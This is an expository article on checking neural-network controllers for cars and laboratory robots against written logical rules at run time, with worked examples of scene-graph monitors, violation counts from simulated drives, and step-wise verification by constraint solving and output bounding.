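# Monitoring neural-network controllers at run time with logical rules over features

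## Controllers, features and monitors

A neural-network controller is a trained neural network, or a system built around one, that turns each observation into an action. In a self-driving car, the observation may be camera images and a speed reading, and the action a steering angle and an acceleration. The controller computes a new action many times a second. Run-time monitoring with feature rules checks those actions while the car drives. Engineers write the rules in the terms people use for traffic, such as "a stopped vehicle is within 10 metres in my lane". A second program, the monitor, tests every action against the rules and raises an alarm when an action breaks one.

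### What the controller computes

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) formalizes the network in the usual way, as a policy $\pi$ that maps each state in a state space to an action in an action space. At step $t$, the controller observes $s_t$ and outputs the action $a_t = \pi(s_t)$. The simplest monitors use only this state-action pair, $(s_t, a_t)$.

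Inside the network there is only arithmetic. A very small controller could compute its action in two stages:

$$h = \max(0,\; W_1 s + b_1), \qquad a = \tanh(W_2 h + b_2)$$

A simple neural-network controller multiplies its inputs by a table of weights $W_1$, adds constants, and sets every negative result to zero. It then multiplies the results by a second table and squeezes the output into the range from −1 to 1. Real controllers stack many such layers. When the actions are a short list instead of a continuous scale, the network typically outputs a score for each, and the controller takes the action with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs match a good driver's actions closely enough or earn enough numerical reward.

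Anyone with access to the network can read every weight, but the weights do not show whether the car brakes behind stopped vehicles. That behaviour, if the network has it, is spread over many weights that also help keep the car in its lane. The $\max(0,\cdot)$ step makes the weights even harder to interpret, because each of its units is either off or active, depending on the input. A network with 100 such units can use up to $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) different linear formulas, and deriving a rule about stopped vehicles would require knowing which formula applies to each image that contains one.

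Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, list this lack of interpretability among the known weaknesses of learned robot policies, along with poor performance in conditions unlike the training data and vulnerability to inputs that an adversary has tampered with. Toledo (2025), in *SD4AS*, a dissertation on safe driving, notes that developers optimise such networks for accuracy, but a network can score well on accuracy without having learned the rules of the road.

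### Features and rules

A feature is a property or relation that is true or false of a state, such as "a vehicle is ahead in the same lane" or "the light is red". Logicians call these atomic propositions. Manganaris and colleagues describe the standard way to attach them to a system, which is a labelling function that maps each state to the set of propositions true in it. Many useful features are about particular objects. In the notation Toledo uses, $Car(x)$ is true if object $x$ is a car, and $isIn(x, y)$ is true if $x$ is in $y$, where $y$ might be a lane.

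Spatial features describe position and distance. They usually consist of a measured number and a threshold, such as "distance at most 10 m". Semantic features describe what things are or what role they play, such as "this light controls my lane". A distance measurement can't determine whether this is true, because the nearest light may control the turning lane beside the car.

Grounding is the step of deciding from raw sensor data whether a feature is true. A camera image is a grid of colour values with no entry for "vehicle ahead". Toledo works through the rule that a car should not steer left if there is a concrete barrier to its left. Even a good object detector outputs only a box with coordinates. To turn that into the yes or no the rule needs, an engineer must still choose how far over and how near a barrier has to be to count as "to the left". *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based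 Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a "fundamental mismatch" between the learned representations inside perception systems and the small set of variables people use to write specifications. A common way to connect the two is the scene graph, whose nodes are the objects in a scene and whose edges are the relations between them. Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues adopted scene graphs for driving rules in *Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs* (2023).

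A feature rule joins features to actions. Its precondition $P$ is a condition on the state that makes the rule apply. Its postcondition is the set $Q$ of actions that the rule then allows. The general form is:

$$\text{for every step } t:\quad P(s_t) \;\Rightarrow\; a_t \in Q$$

The arrow means "if … then" in the logical sense, so when the precondition is false, the rule holds whatever the controller does. For example, a rule about red lights does not constrain a car that has no red light in front of it. When the preconditions of several rules are true at once, the action must lie in the allowed set of each of those rules.

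The convention here differs from one used in the verification literature. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) also uses preconditions and postconditions, but its postcondition is the set of *unsafe* outputs, which is the complement of $Q$ here.

### A car behind a stopped van

In *Correcting Autonomous Vehicle Behavior to Ensure Rule Compliance*, Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues wrote six rules of this kind from the Virginia driving code and ran them in a driving simulator. Under one rule, the car should stop if anything is in the same lane and within 10 m in front of it. To comply, the controller must output an acceleration command between −1.00 and −0.25, on a scale where −1 is full braking and +1 is full acceleration.

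Suppose a car is 8 m behind a stopped van in its own lane, and the controller commands an acceleration of +0.3. Define a feature for any object $x$:

$$near\_ahead(x) \;=\; distance(x) \le 10\text{ m} \;\wedge\; same\_lane(x) \;\wedge\; in\_front(x)$$

The precondition holds when $near\_ahead(x)$ is true for at least one object, and the allowed set $Q$ contains every acceleration from −1 to −0.25.

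1. The monitor takes the van as $x$ and compares distances: 8 is at most 10, so the distance test is true.
2. The van is in the car's lane, so $same\_lane$ is true.
3. The van is in front of the car, so $in\_front$ is true.
4. All three parts hold, so $near\_ahead(\text{van})$ is true. One such object is enough, and the precondition is true of this state.
5. The monitor compares the action with the allowed set: +0.3 is greater than −0.25, so the action is outside $Q$.
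6. The precondition is true and the postcondition false. The rule is broken, and the monitor raises an alarm.

If the controller had commanded −0.5, step 5 would have had the opposite result and the monitor would not have raised an alarm. If the van had been 14 m away, the evaluation would have ended at step 4 because no object was nearby, and the monitor would have accepted +0.3. Adding a cyclist 6 m away in the next lane would not change the result, because the cyclist fails the lane test.

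The definition also includes no test of whether the van is stopped or how fast the car is going. A van 8 m ahead that is pulling away in slow traffic triggers the same alarm, although most drivers behind it would be easing forward too.

### What a monitor is, and how it errs

A monitor is a program that runs beside the controller, evaluates the rules at each step and reports violations. Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, in *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, supply the general vocabulary. The monitor reads a *trace*, the sequence of observations that one run produces, and issues a *verdict* on it. *Instrumentation* is the plumbing that carries observations from the system to the monitor. For driving, *Abstract Scene Graphs* (2025) uses a plain pair of verdicts, true if the scene satisfies the specified spatial properties and false if it violates them. The rule checker that Toledo and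 colleagues built needs only the sensor inputs and the control outputs, so the network between them can stay closed. (If a monitor also blocks or replaces the offending action, it is a shield.)

A monitor can raise a false alarm when the car has met the requirement, or miss a violation when the car has broken it. In the van example, if the perception system misjudges the distance as 11 m, $near\_ahead$ is false and the monitor stays silent while the car accelerates towards the van. If the van is in the next lane but the perception system places it in the car's lane, the monitor raises a false alarm. Toledo and colleagues name both mistakes as limitations of their system, because it relies on a neural network to find the objects.

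Besides bad grounding, false alarms can come from a rule that doesn't accurately express what its writers wanted. If the requirement is that the car must not drive at a stopped vehicle, the alarm over the van pulling away is false even though the monitor measured every distance correctly.

### Three questions about the same rule

"The car obeyed the rule" does not imply "the car is safe", though the two are easy to confuse. Two large steps lie between them, and separate bodies of work deal with each.

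*Did this decision obey the rule?* Monitoring answers this, for one state-action pair at a time. In the example the answer is no.

Step-wise verification checks whether every possible decision would obey the property. It requires that $\pi(s) \in Q$ for every input $s$ in a set $X$ that satisfies the precondition, where $X$ can include inputs the car has never encountered. Marzari and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that chooses between moving forward, left and right from laser distance readings. The robot must never choose "forward" when an obstacle is straight ahead, and $X$ contains the obstacle reading together with every reading that bounded sensor noise could turn it into. The property fails if the network outputs "forward" for any input in $X$.

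Closed-loop verification checks the controller and its environment together, because each action changes what the controller observes next. Marzari and colleagues require that no run starting in a given set of initial states ever enters an unsafe state, such as a collision. Checking this requires some description of how the environment behaves, such as how a car's brakes respond and what a nearby van may do.

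A correct alarm disproves the step-wise claim for any set $X$ that contains the state that triggered it, but even a million steps without an alarm do not prove the claim. A step-wise proof does not settle the closed-loop question. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be robust at each step and still become unsafe as small errors compound over a long run.

A controller can obey the van rule and still crash. Suppose that a command of −0.25 slows the car by 2 metres per second every second. A car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) then needs $10^2 / (2 \times 2) = 25$ m to stop, but the rule does not apply until the van is 10 m away. If the controller coasts up to that point and commands exactly −0.25 from there on, every action lies in the allowed set and the monitor never raises an alarm, but the car hits the van at $\sqrt{100 - 2 \times 2 \times 10} \approx 7.7$ m/s. Conversely, a car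 that commands +0.3 for a tenth of a second and then brakes hard may break the rule but still stop well before the van.

A requirement like the van rule, which one can judge from a single state-action pair, is a step-wise property. "The car never hits anything" is a closed-loop property, which is a requirement on the whole sequence of states that the controller and environment produce together.

### Where run-time verification comes from

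Checking a running system against a formal specification, usually called run-time verification, comes from software engineering and is older than neural-network controllers. Kannan, Kim and colleagues recall in *A Retrospective Look at the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) Framework* that they began their project, funded from 1997 to 2002, because proving programs safe in advance was difficult, while monitoring them looked feasible but had no formal framework. Havelund and Roşu (2001), at NASA's Ames Research Center, describe a similar motive in *Monitoring Java Programs with Java PathExplorer*. Their group's model checkers, which explore every state a program can reach, could handle a few million states but failed on large programs. So they built an observer that receives events from a program as it runs and checks them against formulas in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always"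 and "eventually". In a trial on 90,000 lines of control software for a rover, the tool's error-detection part found a potential deadlock that testing had missed. The field took its name from a workshop in Paris on 23 July 2001, listed in the computer-science bibliography dblp as *1st RV@CAV 2001*, which became a yearly conference in 2010. Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* that run-time verification gives up completeness to become applicable to more systems, since it observes only some runs, and usually only the beginning of a run that could go on for ever.

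Both of the early tools separated the high-level properties from the definitions that tied them to the program's variables and function calls. Feature rules have the same two layers, with $near\_ahead$ defined in one place and the braking rule in another. The definitions used to be the easier layer, because a monitor for a Java program can read the value of a variable exactly, whereas a monitor for a car has to infer "vehicle ahead" from pixels.

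### Three positions

Researchers disagree about how to handle neural-network controllers whose rules nobody can read. Some would write explicit rules and check every decision against them at run time, accepting that these checks reveal little about decisions the controller has not yet made. Others want a proof before deployment that the network satisfies its specification for every input or every run in a stated set. A third group doubts that people can write adequate rules for the failures that matter and trains the monitor from data instead. Manganaris and colleagues describe learned monitors that flag states resembling known failures or states unlike anything in the training data, and report that these monitors work on real one-armed and two-armed robots.

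## The case for checking each decision against written rules

Researchers who want to check every decision at run time start from the limits of testing. *Scene Flow Specifications* (2025) cites an estimate that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 11 billion miles to demonstrate that they are as safe as human drivers, measured by deaths. All the autonomous vehicles registered in California drove about 9 million miles in 2023. The demonstration would take about 1,200 years at that rate. Even at a hundred times that rate, it would take 12 years, and developers would have retrained the controller many times by then, so networks no longer in use would have driven most of the miles.

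Simulated driving is cheaper, but each test scenario is one finite sequence of scenes. Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues (2026) point out in *MakSafe* that even a large library of scenarios cannot cover every way traffic may develop from a single scene. A rule such as "stay more than two seconds from a collision with the vehicle in front" applies to any traffic the car meets, including traffic that nobody thought to simulate.

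### What the monitor can do without

A closed-loop proof is only as reliable as its description of the environment. A monitor for feature rules needs no such description, because it evaluates the rule on the state the car is actually in. Manganaris and colleagues describe run-time monitoring as trading weaker guarantees for considerable scalability. Supporters think this is a good trade for a large network that takes in camera images. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls run-time safety envelopes particularly attractive when nobody can completely verify the perception or learning components, since the formal reasoning can then focus on the conditions for safe operation.

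The monitor also needs no access to the network. In their work on correcting rule violations, Toledo and colleagues contrast this with two methods that do depend on how the car works inside. T4PC adds a penalty for broken rules during training, so it only works on a controller that consists of trainable, differentiable parts. REDriver alters the car's plans while it drives, so it needs a car with separate perception, planning and control modules, and it can only use features that the perception module already outputs. A monitor that stays outside the network works with both kinds of car. It also keeps working when the manufacturer replaces the network. An insurer or a licensing authority could run such a monitor without ever seeing the weights. (The independence has a limit: if the monitor and the controller use the same camera, mud on the lens affects both.)

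People can also read the rules. Toledo and colleagues label each rule with the section of the Virginia driving code it comes from, so a lawyer who knows nothing about neural networks can compare "the car must not be in the opposing lane" with § 46.2-804 and object if the two differ. An engineer investigating an alarm can see which rule the car broke, at which step, and which features were true then.

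An alarm of this kind comes only once the car has broken the rule, but *Scene Flow Specifications* gives several reasons why it is still useful. A car that has drifted into the opposing lane can often steer back. If relying on that is too risky, engineers can get an earlier alarm by writing a stricter rule with a margin, such as "do not come within 25 cm of the opposing lane". A fleet of cars with monitors also serves as a very large field test that records how often each rule was broken. And a monitor that detects another driver failing to give way can prompt the car to be careful.

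### From sensor data to a scene graph

The Scene Graph Safety Monitor (SGSM), which Toledo and colleagues presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2024, puts these ideas into practice. It turns sensor data into a scene graph, queries the graph to evaluate features, and feeds the results to a small automaton that tracks whether the car has broken the rule.

Toledo defines a scene graph as a set of nodes $V$ and directed edges $E$ with three functions. The function $kind$ gives the type of a node, such as car, lane or stop sign; $rel$ gives the relation that an edge stands for, such as $isIn$ or $controlsTrafficOf$; and $att$ gives attributes, such as the speed of a car or the colour of a light. The node $Ego$ always stands for the car that carries the monitor. When this car is waiting at a red light, the graph has three nodes, which are $Ego$, its lane and the traffic light. An $isIn$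 edge runs from $Ego$ to the lane, a $controlsTrafficOf$ edge runs from the light to the lane, and the light has the attribute "red".

Toledo considered simpler representations and found that each lacked information that driving rules need. A description in ordinary language may mention a traffic light without its colour, or call a van "close" without giving a distance. Two-dimensional boxes around objects in an image have no depth. Three-dimensional boxes include depth, but a list of them does not record which light controls which lane, whereas a scene graph records that relationship as an edge.

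For the 2024 study, Toledo and colleagues built the graphs from the internal state of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, rather than from sensor data. Their generator reads the true position of every object. It computes the layout of roads, lanes and signs once, when the simulation starts. At each step, it cuts out the part of that layout around the car and adds the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists there. It then merges the many small road segments into whole lanes, because the rules refer to lanes. The monitor therefore worked with ground-truth features, and the researchers did not measure how errors in estimated features would change its verdicts. These features can also include information that no sensor could supply, such as the position of a pedestrian whom a truck completely hides from the cameras.

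Another component, the annotator, adds the car's speed and the controller's latest steering, throttle and brake commands to the $Ego$ node. Because the graph then includes the action, the same query language can test both the state and the action.

### Queries and an automaton for the stop-sign rule

The query language has three main operators. Each takes a set of nodes and returns another:

$$relSet(V_1, r) = \{\,v_2 : v_1 \in V_1,\ (v_1, v_2) \in E,\ rel(v_1, v_2) = r\,\}$$

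$$relSetR(V_1, r) = \{\,v_2 : v_1 \in V_1,\ (v_2, v_1) \in E,\ rel(v_2, v_1) = r\,\}$$

$$filterByAttr(V_1, m, f) = \{\,v \in V_1 : f(att(v)[m]) \text{ is true}\,\}$$

The operator $relSet$ follows edges labelled $r$ forwards from the nodes in $V_1$, and $relSetR$ follows them backwards. For example, $relSet(Ego, isIn)$ is the set of lanes the car is in, and applying $relSetR$ with $isIn$ to those lanes returns everything in them. The operator $filterByAttr$ keeps the nodes whose attribute $m$ passes a test $f$. To turn a set into a feature, which has to be true or false, the rule writer counts the set's members.

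Consider the rule that a car must stop for a stop signal (§ 46.2-821). It needs two features, and less-lab-uva's *Scene Graph Safety Monitoring (SGSM)*, the code repository for the study, lists the queries for both. The first feature is whether a stop signal controls the car's lane:

$$\begin{aligned} stopSigns &= filterByAttr(V,\ kind,\ x = \text{stopSign}) \\ stopSignLanes &= relSet(stopSigns,\ controlsTrafficOf) \\ egoLanes &= relSet(Ego,\ isIn) \\ hasStop &\;\Leftrightarrow\; |stopSignLanes \cap egoLanes| > 0 \end{aligned}$$

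The other feature, $isStopped$, is true if $filterByAttr(Ego, speed, x < \epsilon)$ contains exactly one node, where $\epsilon$ is a speed close to zero. Only the $Ego$ node can be in that set, so it has one node when the car is stopped and is otherwise empty.

No single state-action pair can settle whether a car stopped before it passed the sign. The rule therefore needs temporal logic:

$$G\big((\lnot hasStop \wedge X\, hasStop) \rightarrow X\,(hasStop \;U\; (isStopped \vee G\, hasStop))\big)$$

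Here $G$ means "at every step from now on", $X$ means "at the next step", and $U$ means "until". If no signal controls the car's lane at one step and one does at the next, that signal must keep controlling the lane until the car has stopped. The last part, $G\,hasStop$, means that a run that ends while the car is still approaching the sign is not a violation.

Before the drive begins, SGSM compiles the formula into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a table for moving between them. The automaton for the stop-sign rule has four states:

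| State | Situation | Signal, moving | Signal, stopped | No signal, moving | No signal, stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Start of the run, or the car has already stopped for this signal | S1 | S1 | S2 | S2 |
| S2 | No signal controls the lane | S3 | S1 | S2 | S2 |
| S3 | A signal controls the lane and the car has not yet stopped | S3 | S1 | S4 | S2 |
| S4 | Violation | S4 | S4 | S4 | S4 |

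At each step the monitor evaluates the two features, looks up the next state and reports a violation if that state is S4. Toledo traces one such case, in which a driving system called TCP runs a stop line:

1. At 9.5 seconds no signal controls the lane and the car is doing 10 mph, so the automaton is in S2.
2. At 21 seconds a stop line appears in the graph with an edge to the car's lane. The car is still moving, and the automaton goes to S3.
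3. At 22 seconds both features are unchanged, and so is the state.
4. At 23 seconds the car has entered the junction without stopping. The line no longer controls its lane, and the automaton goes to S4.

The whole chain from the graph to the verdict is open to inspection, and so are its gaps. The automaton accepts any stop while the signal controls the lane. A driver who halts 30 metres short of the line and then rolls across it at walking pace goes from S3 to S1 to S2 without an alarm. If two stop signs follow each other along the same lane, one stop can satisfy the monitor for both. Toledo acknowledges both problems and calls the formula necessary but insufficient for meeting the law. (The feature $hasStop$ also records only that some signal controls the lane, not which one, and rules that follow one particular object over time need a richer language.)

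### 188 violations in 30 simulated drives

Toledo and colleagues wrote nine rules from the Virginia code. Three of the rules contain a speed or time limit that the law doesn't specify, so they made three versions of each, for a total of 15 monitors. For the rule against straddling two lanes, for example, they chose limits of 5, 10 and 15 seconds based on measurements of human lane changes, which last 4.6 seconds on average and 13.3 at most.

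They then monitored the three systems that led the CARLA Autonomous Driving Leaderboard in June 2022, so the results apply to research systems of that period. The three have different architectures. TCP computes its commands from one camera image, the car's speed and the coordinates of its goal. InterFuser combines several camera images with laser measurements in one large network and sends the outputs to a separate controller. LAV uses one network to map the surroundings, a planner to choose a path across the map, and another network to decide when to brake. All 15 monitors ran on all three systems, which supports the claim that the approach doesn't depend on the architecture.

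Each system drove ten routes, and the monitors checked the rules twice a second. The table gives the number of routes on which each system broke each rule. Where there are three numbers, they correspond to the three limits in order.

| Rule | InterFuser | LAV | TCP | All (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of the opposing lane | 3 | 6 | 6 | 15 |
| Stay on the road | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| In the rightmost lane, do not steer right | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
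| Within 4 m of something ahead in the lane, go no faster than 5 / 10 / 15 m/s | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| No throttle when the gap to a vehicle falls below 4 m | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Do not stop without cause | 9 | 2 | 6 | 17 |
| Outside junctions, do not straddle lanes for over 5 / 10 / 15 s | 10 / 5 / 5 | 8 / 6 / 5 | 5 / 3 / 3 | 23 / 14 / 13 |
| Leave a junction within 5 / 10 / 15 s | 10 / 5 / 5 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 8 / 0 / 0 | 28 / 11 / 6 |
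| Stop for a stop signal | 7 | 7 | 8 | 22 |
| **Total (of 150 per system)** | **72** | **65** | **51** | **188 (of 450)** |

InterFuser broke 11 of the 15 rule versions at least once, LAV broke 12 and TCP broke 9, which gives the study's headline figure of 71% (32 of 45). Some of the violations were clearly dangerous. On one right-hand bend, InterFuser steered too little and drifted into the opposing lane. On 22 of the 30 drives, the car passed a stop signal without stopping.

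The totals can count one incident several times, though. For example, a car that straddles two lanes for 16 seconds sets off three monitors. Counting each rule once per route, at its strictest limit, gives 144 violations out of a possible 270. The ranking of the systems also depends heavily on the time limits. TCP's entire lead of 21 over InterFuser comes from the rules on straddling lanes and leaving junctions. On the other seven rules, LAV does best with 29 violations, while InterFuser and TCP have 32 each. TCP has the lowest total but ran stop signals on more routes than either of the others.

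The count of 188 also doesn't show how often a car broke a rule within one drive, or for how long. The violation state has no exit, so each monitor can report at most one violation per route, whether a wheel is over the line for half a second or a violation lasts nine minutes. In *The SGSM framework*, Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues extended the system so that a monitor can reset once the car complies again. They counted almost 1,400 separate violations over 30 drives, the longest lasting 9.25 minutes.

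### Alarms that tell more about the rule than the car

Under the rule "do not stop without cause", a moving car should not stop if there is nothing in its lane within 7 metres and neither a red light nor a stop sign controls the lane. The rule produced 17 alarms, and Toledo and colleagues examined each one. In 9 cases, the car had stopped in the road for no good reason. In 4 cases, it had stopped for a stationary vehicle a little more than 7 metres ahead. In the remaining 4, a traffic light was just changing from red.

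So 8 of the 17 alarms were false. Perception errors cannot have caused them, because the features came straight from the simulator. The monitor evaluated the rule correctly each time, but the rule was a poor statement of what its writers wanted. Stopping 8 metres behind a stationary vehicle is ordinary driving. The Virginia code forbids following another vehicle more closely "than is reasonable and prudent" and gives no figure of 7 metres. Toledo and colleagues took their distances of 4 and 7 metres from relations called "near collision" and "super near" in earlier scene-graph software.

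They report this kind of review only for the one rule, but judging by the table, others seem to have similar trouble. All three systems broke the rule against steering right in the rightmost lane on every route. The published queries count any steering command above zero as steering right, and any lane with no other lane to its right as the rightmost. A car that follows a right-hand bend in that lane therefore breaks the rule. On a road with one lane in each direction, a car on such a bend can't obey both this rule and the rule about the opposing lane. These 30 violations, 16% of the total, probably indicate very little about the controllers.

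A badly chosen threshold can also let bad driving go undetected. The speed-limit rule raised no alarms, which Toledo reads as a sign that the systems kept a sufficient distance from the vehicles ahead. But the rule only applies within 4 metres. If a car follows another at a distance of 6 metres and a speed of 15 m/s (54 km/h), it is only 0.4 seconds behind, yet the monitor would raise no alarm.

Supporters of written rules can fairly reply that a reader can find all of these faults. It takes no machine-learning expertise to see that 7 metres is too short, or that a car has to steer right on a right-hand bend. The study is also easy to repeat, because the code repository includes a script that downloads the recorded scene graphs, checks the rules and regenerates the table of violations. Anyone who thinks 10 seconds is too long to straddle two lanes can change that limit in the rules and run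 the check again. (The distances are harder to change, because the scene-graph generator fixes them.)

Repairing a rule is harder than finding the fault in it. If engineers raised the distance threshold from 7 to 12 metres, the alarms over cars waiting a little further back would probably disappear, but the monitor would also accept a car that stops 11 metres short of a queue and blocks the junction behind it. Readable rules let people debate this trade-off, but someone still has to make the decision for each rule.

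### Laboratory rules for robot arms

The same approach works outside traffic, where the rules may already exist in writing by the hundred. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, start from sentences in safety manuals and chemical hazard statements and turn them into monitors for laboratory robots. One of their examples is a rule for hydrochloric acid, which must not be mixed with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of household bleach. A fine-tuned language model translates each sentence into a form with six fields. For the acid rule, they are:

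- the type of constraint: chemical incompatibility
- the substances: hydrochloric acid and sodium hypochlorite
- the actions that make the monitor check the rule: pour, transfer, mix
- the condition: the destination container must not already contain an incompatible substance
- the severity: high
- the response: block the action

A compiler then turns the form into a monitor by choosing a ready-made check for that type of constraint and filling in the substances and thresholds. It rejects forms that it can't process. No language model is involved while the robot works. At each step, the monitors whose action list matches the proposed action check that action against the contents, volume and temperature of every container. They can pass, modify or block the action, so LabGuard is a shield in the sense used here.

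Yang and colleagues tested LabGuard in a laboratory simulator with a controller called ACT, which learns to handle objects from about 50 demonstrations per task. Across 14 tasks, LabGuard changed between 0.07% and 0.42% of the controller's actions, and the success rate did not fall on any task. The rate hardly changed on easy tasks such as picking up an object (94.3% to 95.0%), but it rose from 33.3% to 46.7% for heating a liquid and from 8.3% to 15.0% for cleaning a beaker. These larger gains are uncertain, since the results for heating varied by about 10 percentage points between three runs with different random seeds. The experiment is fairly good evidence that such monitors need not hinder a robot, and weaker evidence that they help it succeed.

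It is harder to establish how much safer the rules made the robot. The abstract reports a drop in unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%, but the robots had monitors in both cases. The first figure is for rules translated by an off-the-shelf language model, and the second is for rules from the paper's best translator. The paper directly compares robots with and without the system on one task, a pouring exercise designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. The full system cut violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt and raised the success rate from 10% to 40%. The largest single contribution came from a filter that uses none of the laboratory's written rules. It limits the arm's speed and keeps its joints away from their end positions, and on its own it reduced violations to 0.9 per attempt.

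Yang and colleagues also replayed 70 dangerous scenarios. The monitors caught 54 with hand-labelled rules and 41 with machine-translated ones. The 16 missed with hand-labelled rules involved hazards for which LabGuard has no type of check, such as a reaction that gives off heat, so even a perfect translation would have missed them. The translator is much better at recognising when a rule applies than at stating its condition. For rules from a kind of source not seen in training, it reproduced the exact condition only 23% of the time. A safety officer who approves the English sentence has therefore not approved the check that runs on the robot. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends comparing every machine-written monitor with its source before anyone relies on it.

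In *ManiGuard*, the largest trial of rules for robots, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded rule violations but did not try to prevent them. They wrote temporal-logic rules for 200 household tasks, compiled the rules into automata as SGSM does, and checked more than 23,000 simulated runs of large pretrained robot controllers, again taking the features from the simulator. In 6% to 21% of the runs that completed the task, the robot broke a safety rule along the way. A benchmark that scored only task completion would have counted these runs as successes. Two controllers with nearly the same success rate differed by six percentage points in how often they broke the rules.

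Before any additional training, the controllers appeared safe in 78% to 83% of runs, but in many of those the robot followed the rules only because it didn't engage with any object. For example, a robot that never touches a glass can't spill it. In runs where the robot did engage with an object, the controllers broke a rule 30% to 54% of the time.

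## The case for proving the controller safe before deployment

A monitor raises its alarm only after the controller has made a bad decision. Supporters of formal verification want to find every such decision before anyone drives the car.

A proof covers every input in a region, including inputs that no test or drive has reached. Testing can't do this. Even for a controller that takes just five numbers as input, trying every combination of 100 values for each would take 10 billion tests, and the controller could still do something dangerous between two neighbouring values.

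A failed proof is useful too, because the verifier, the program that attempts the proof, can often return a counterexample, a specific input for which the controller breaks the rule. Engineers can then retrain the network before deployment. *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) automates this process. Its system trains a controller, tries to prove a list of properties, adjusts the training rewards according to how far the controller is from satisfying them, and repeats until it has proved them all. To measure that distance, it searches for the strictest version of a property that the network already satisfies. For example, if the network's output should always be above 0, the system might at first prove only that it is always above −5 and, after more training, that it is always above −2.

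Unlike a monitor, though, the verifier needs the network's weights, and someone has to run the proof again whenever those weights change.

### Searching for an unsafe input

In practice, step-wise verification is a search for a violation. Given a controller $f$, an input region $X$ and the set $Y$ of unsafe outputs (every action outside $Q$), the verifier has to settle one question:

$$\text{Is there an } x \in X \text{ with } f(x) \in Y\,?$$

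If the answer is no, the rule holds everywhere in $X$.

Take the van rule again, with its limit of −0.25 within 10 metres. Suppose that a toy controller has a single input, the distance $d$ in metres to the vehicle ahead, and two units of the $\max(0,\cdot)$ kind, which engineers call ReLUs:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 1 - 0.2d), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; 1.5 - 0.2d), \qquad a = h_1 - h_2 - 0.3$$

The region $X$ is every distance from 0 to 10 m, and an output is unsafe if $a > -0.25$.

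One family of methods treats this as a puzzle with constraints. Each ReLU is either on, in which case its output equals its input, or off, in which case its output is zero. Once the solver has assumed a pattern of on and off, everything left is a linear equation or inequality, and computers can quickly decide whether a set of those has a solution. Two units have four patterns:

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Distances with this pattern | Output $a$ | Unsafe output possible? |
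|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0 to 5 m | −0.8 | no |
| off | on | 5 to 7.5 m | $0.2d - 1.8$, at most −0.3 | no |
| off | off | 7.5 to 10 m | −0.3 | no |
| on | off | none ($d$ would have to be below 5 and above 7.5) | | no |

None of the patterns allows an unsafe output, so the controller obeys the rule at every distance up to 10 m. If the last constant in the formula were −0.2 instead of −0.3, the third row would give $a = -0.2$, and the solver would return a counterexample such as $d = 8$.

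Reluplex, a solver from 2017, and its successor Marabou use this principle without listing every pattern. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, by allowing a ReLU's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent. It then tries to repair the inconsistency, and splits the unit into its two cases only when the repairs keep failing.

### Bounding the output

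The other family of methods calculates a range that is guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce on $X$, without searching for a particular bad input. If that range does not overlap $Y$, the rule holds.

The simplest version passes intervals through the network. For distances from 0 to 10 m, $1 - 0.2d$ lies between −1 and 1, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1. Similarly, $1.5 - 0.2d$ lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 1.5. Combining the largest $h_1$ with the smallest $h_2$ gives an upper bound on the output of $1 - 0 - 0.3 = 0.7$. This is above −0.25, so the verifier has proved nothing. It has not found a violation either, because $h_1$ reaches 1 only at 0 m and $h_2$ reaches 0 only at 7.5 m or more. The bound is too loose because the interval calculation ignores that both units depend on the same distance.

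The usual remedy is branch-and-bound. The verifier cuts the region in two, calculates new bounds for each half, and cuts again wherever the result is still undecided:

| Distances | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $a$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 m | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1.5 | −1.8 to 0.7 | undecided, cut at 5 m |
| 5 to 10 m | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.8 to −0.3 | proved |
| 0 to 5 m | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | −1.8 to 0.2 | undecided, cut at 2.5 m |
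| 0 to 2.5 m | 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 1.5 | −1.3 to −0.3 | proved |
| 2.5 to 5 m | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | −1.3 to −0.3 | proved |

Better verifiers need fewer cuts because they carry linear formulas through the network instead of bare intervals. If the input $z$ of a ReLU can lie anywhere between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, two straight lines enclose its output:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l} \qquad \text{for any } \alpha \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

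For the first unit, the upper line gives $h_1 \le 1 - 0.1d$. For the second, the lower line with $\alpha = 0.5$ gives $h_2 \ge 0.75 - 0.1d$. Subtracting cancels the distance terms, and the bound over the whole 10 metres is $a \le -0.05$. This is much tighter than 0.7 but still not enough. Splitting the range at 5 m completes the proof, because below 5 m both units are on and $a$ is exactly −0.8, and above 5 m the first unit is off and $a$ is at most −0.3.

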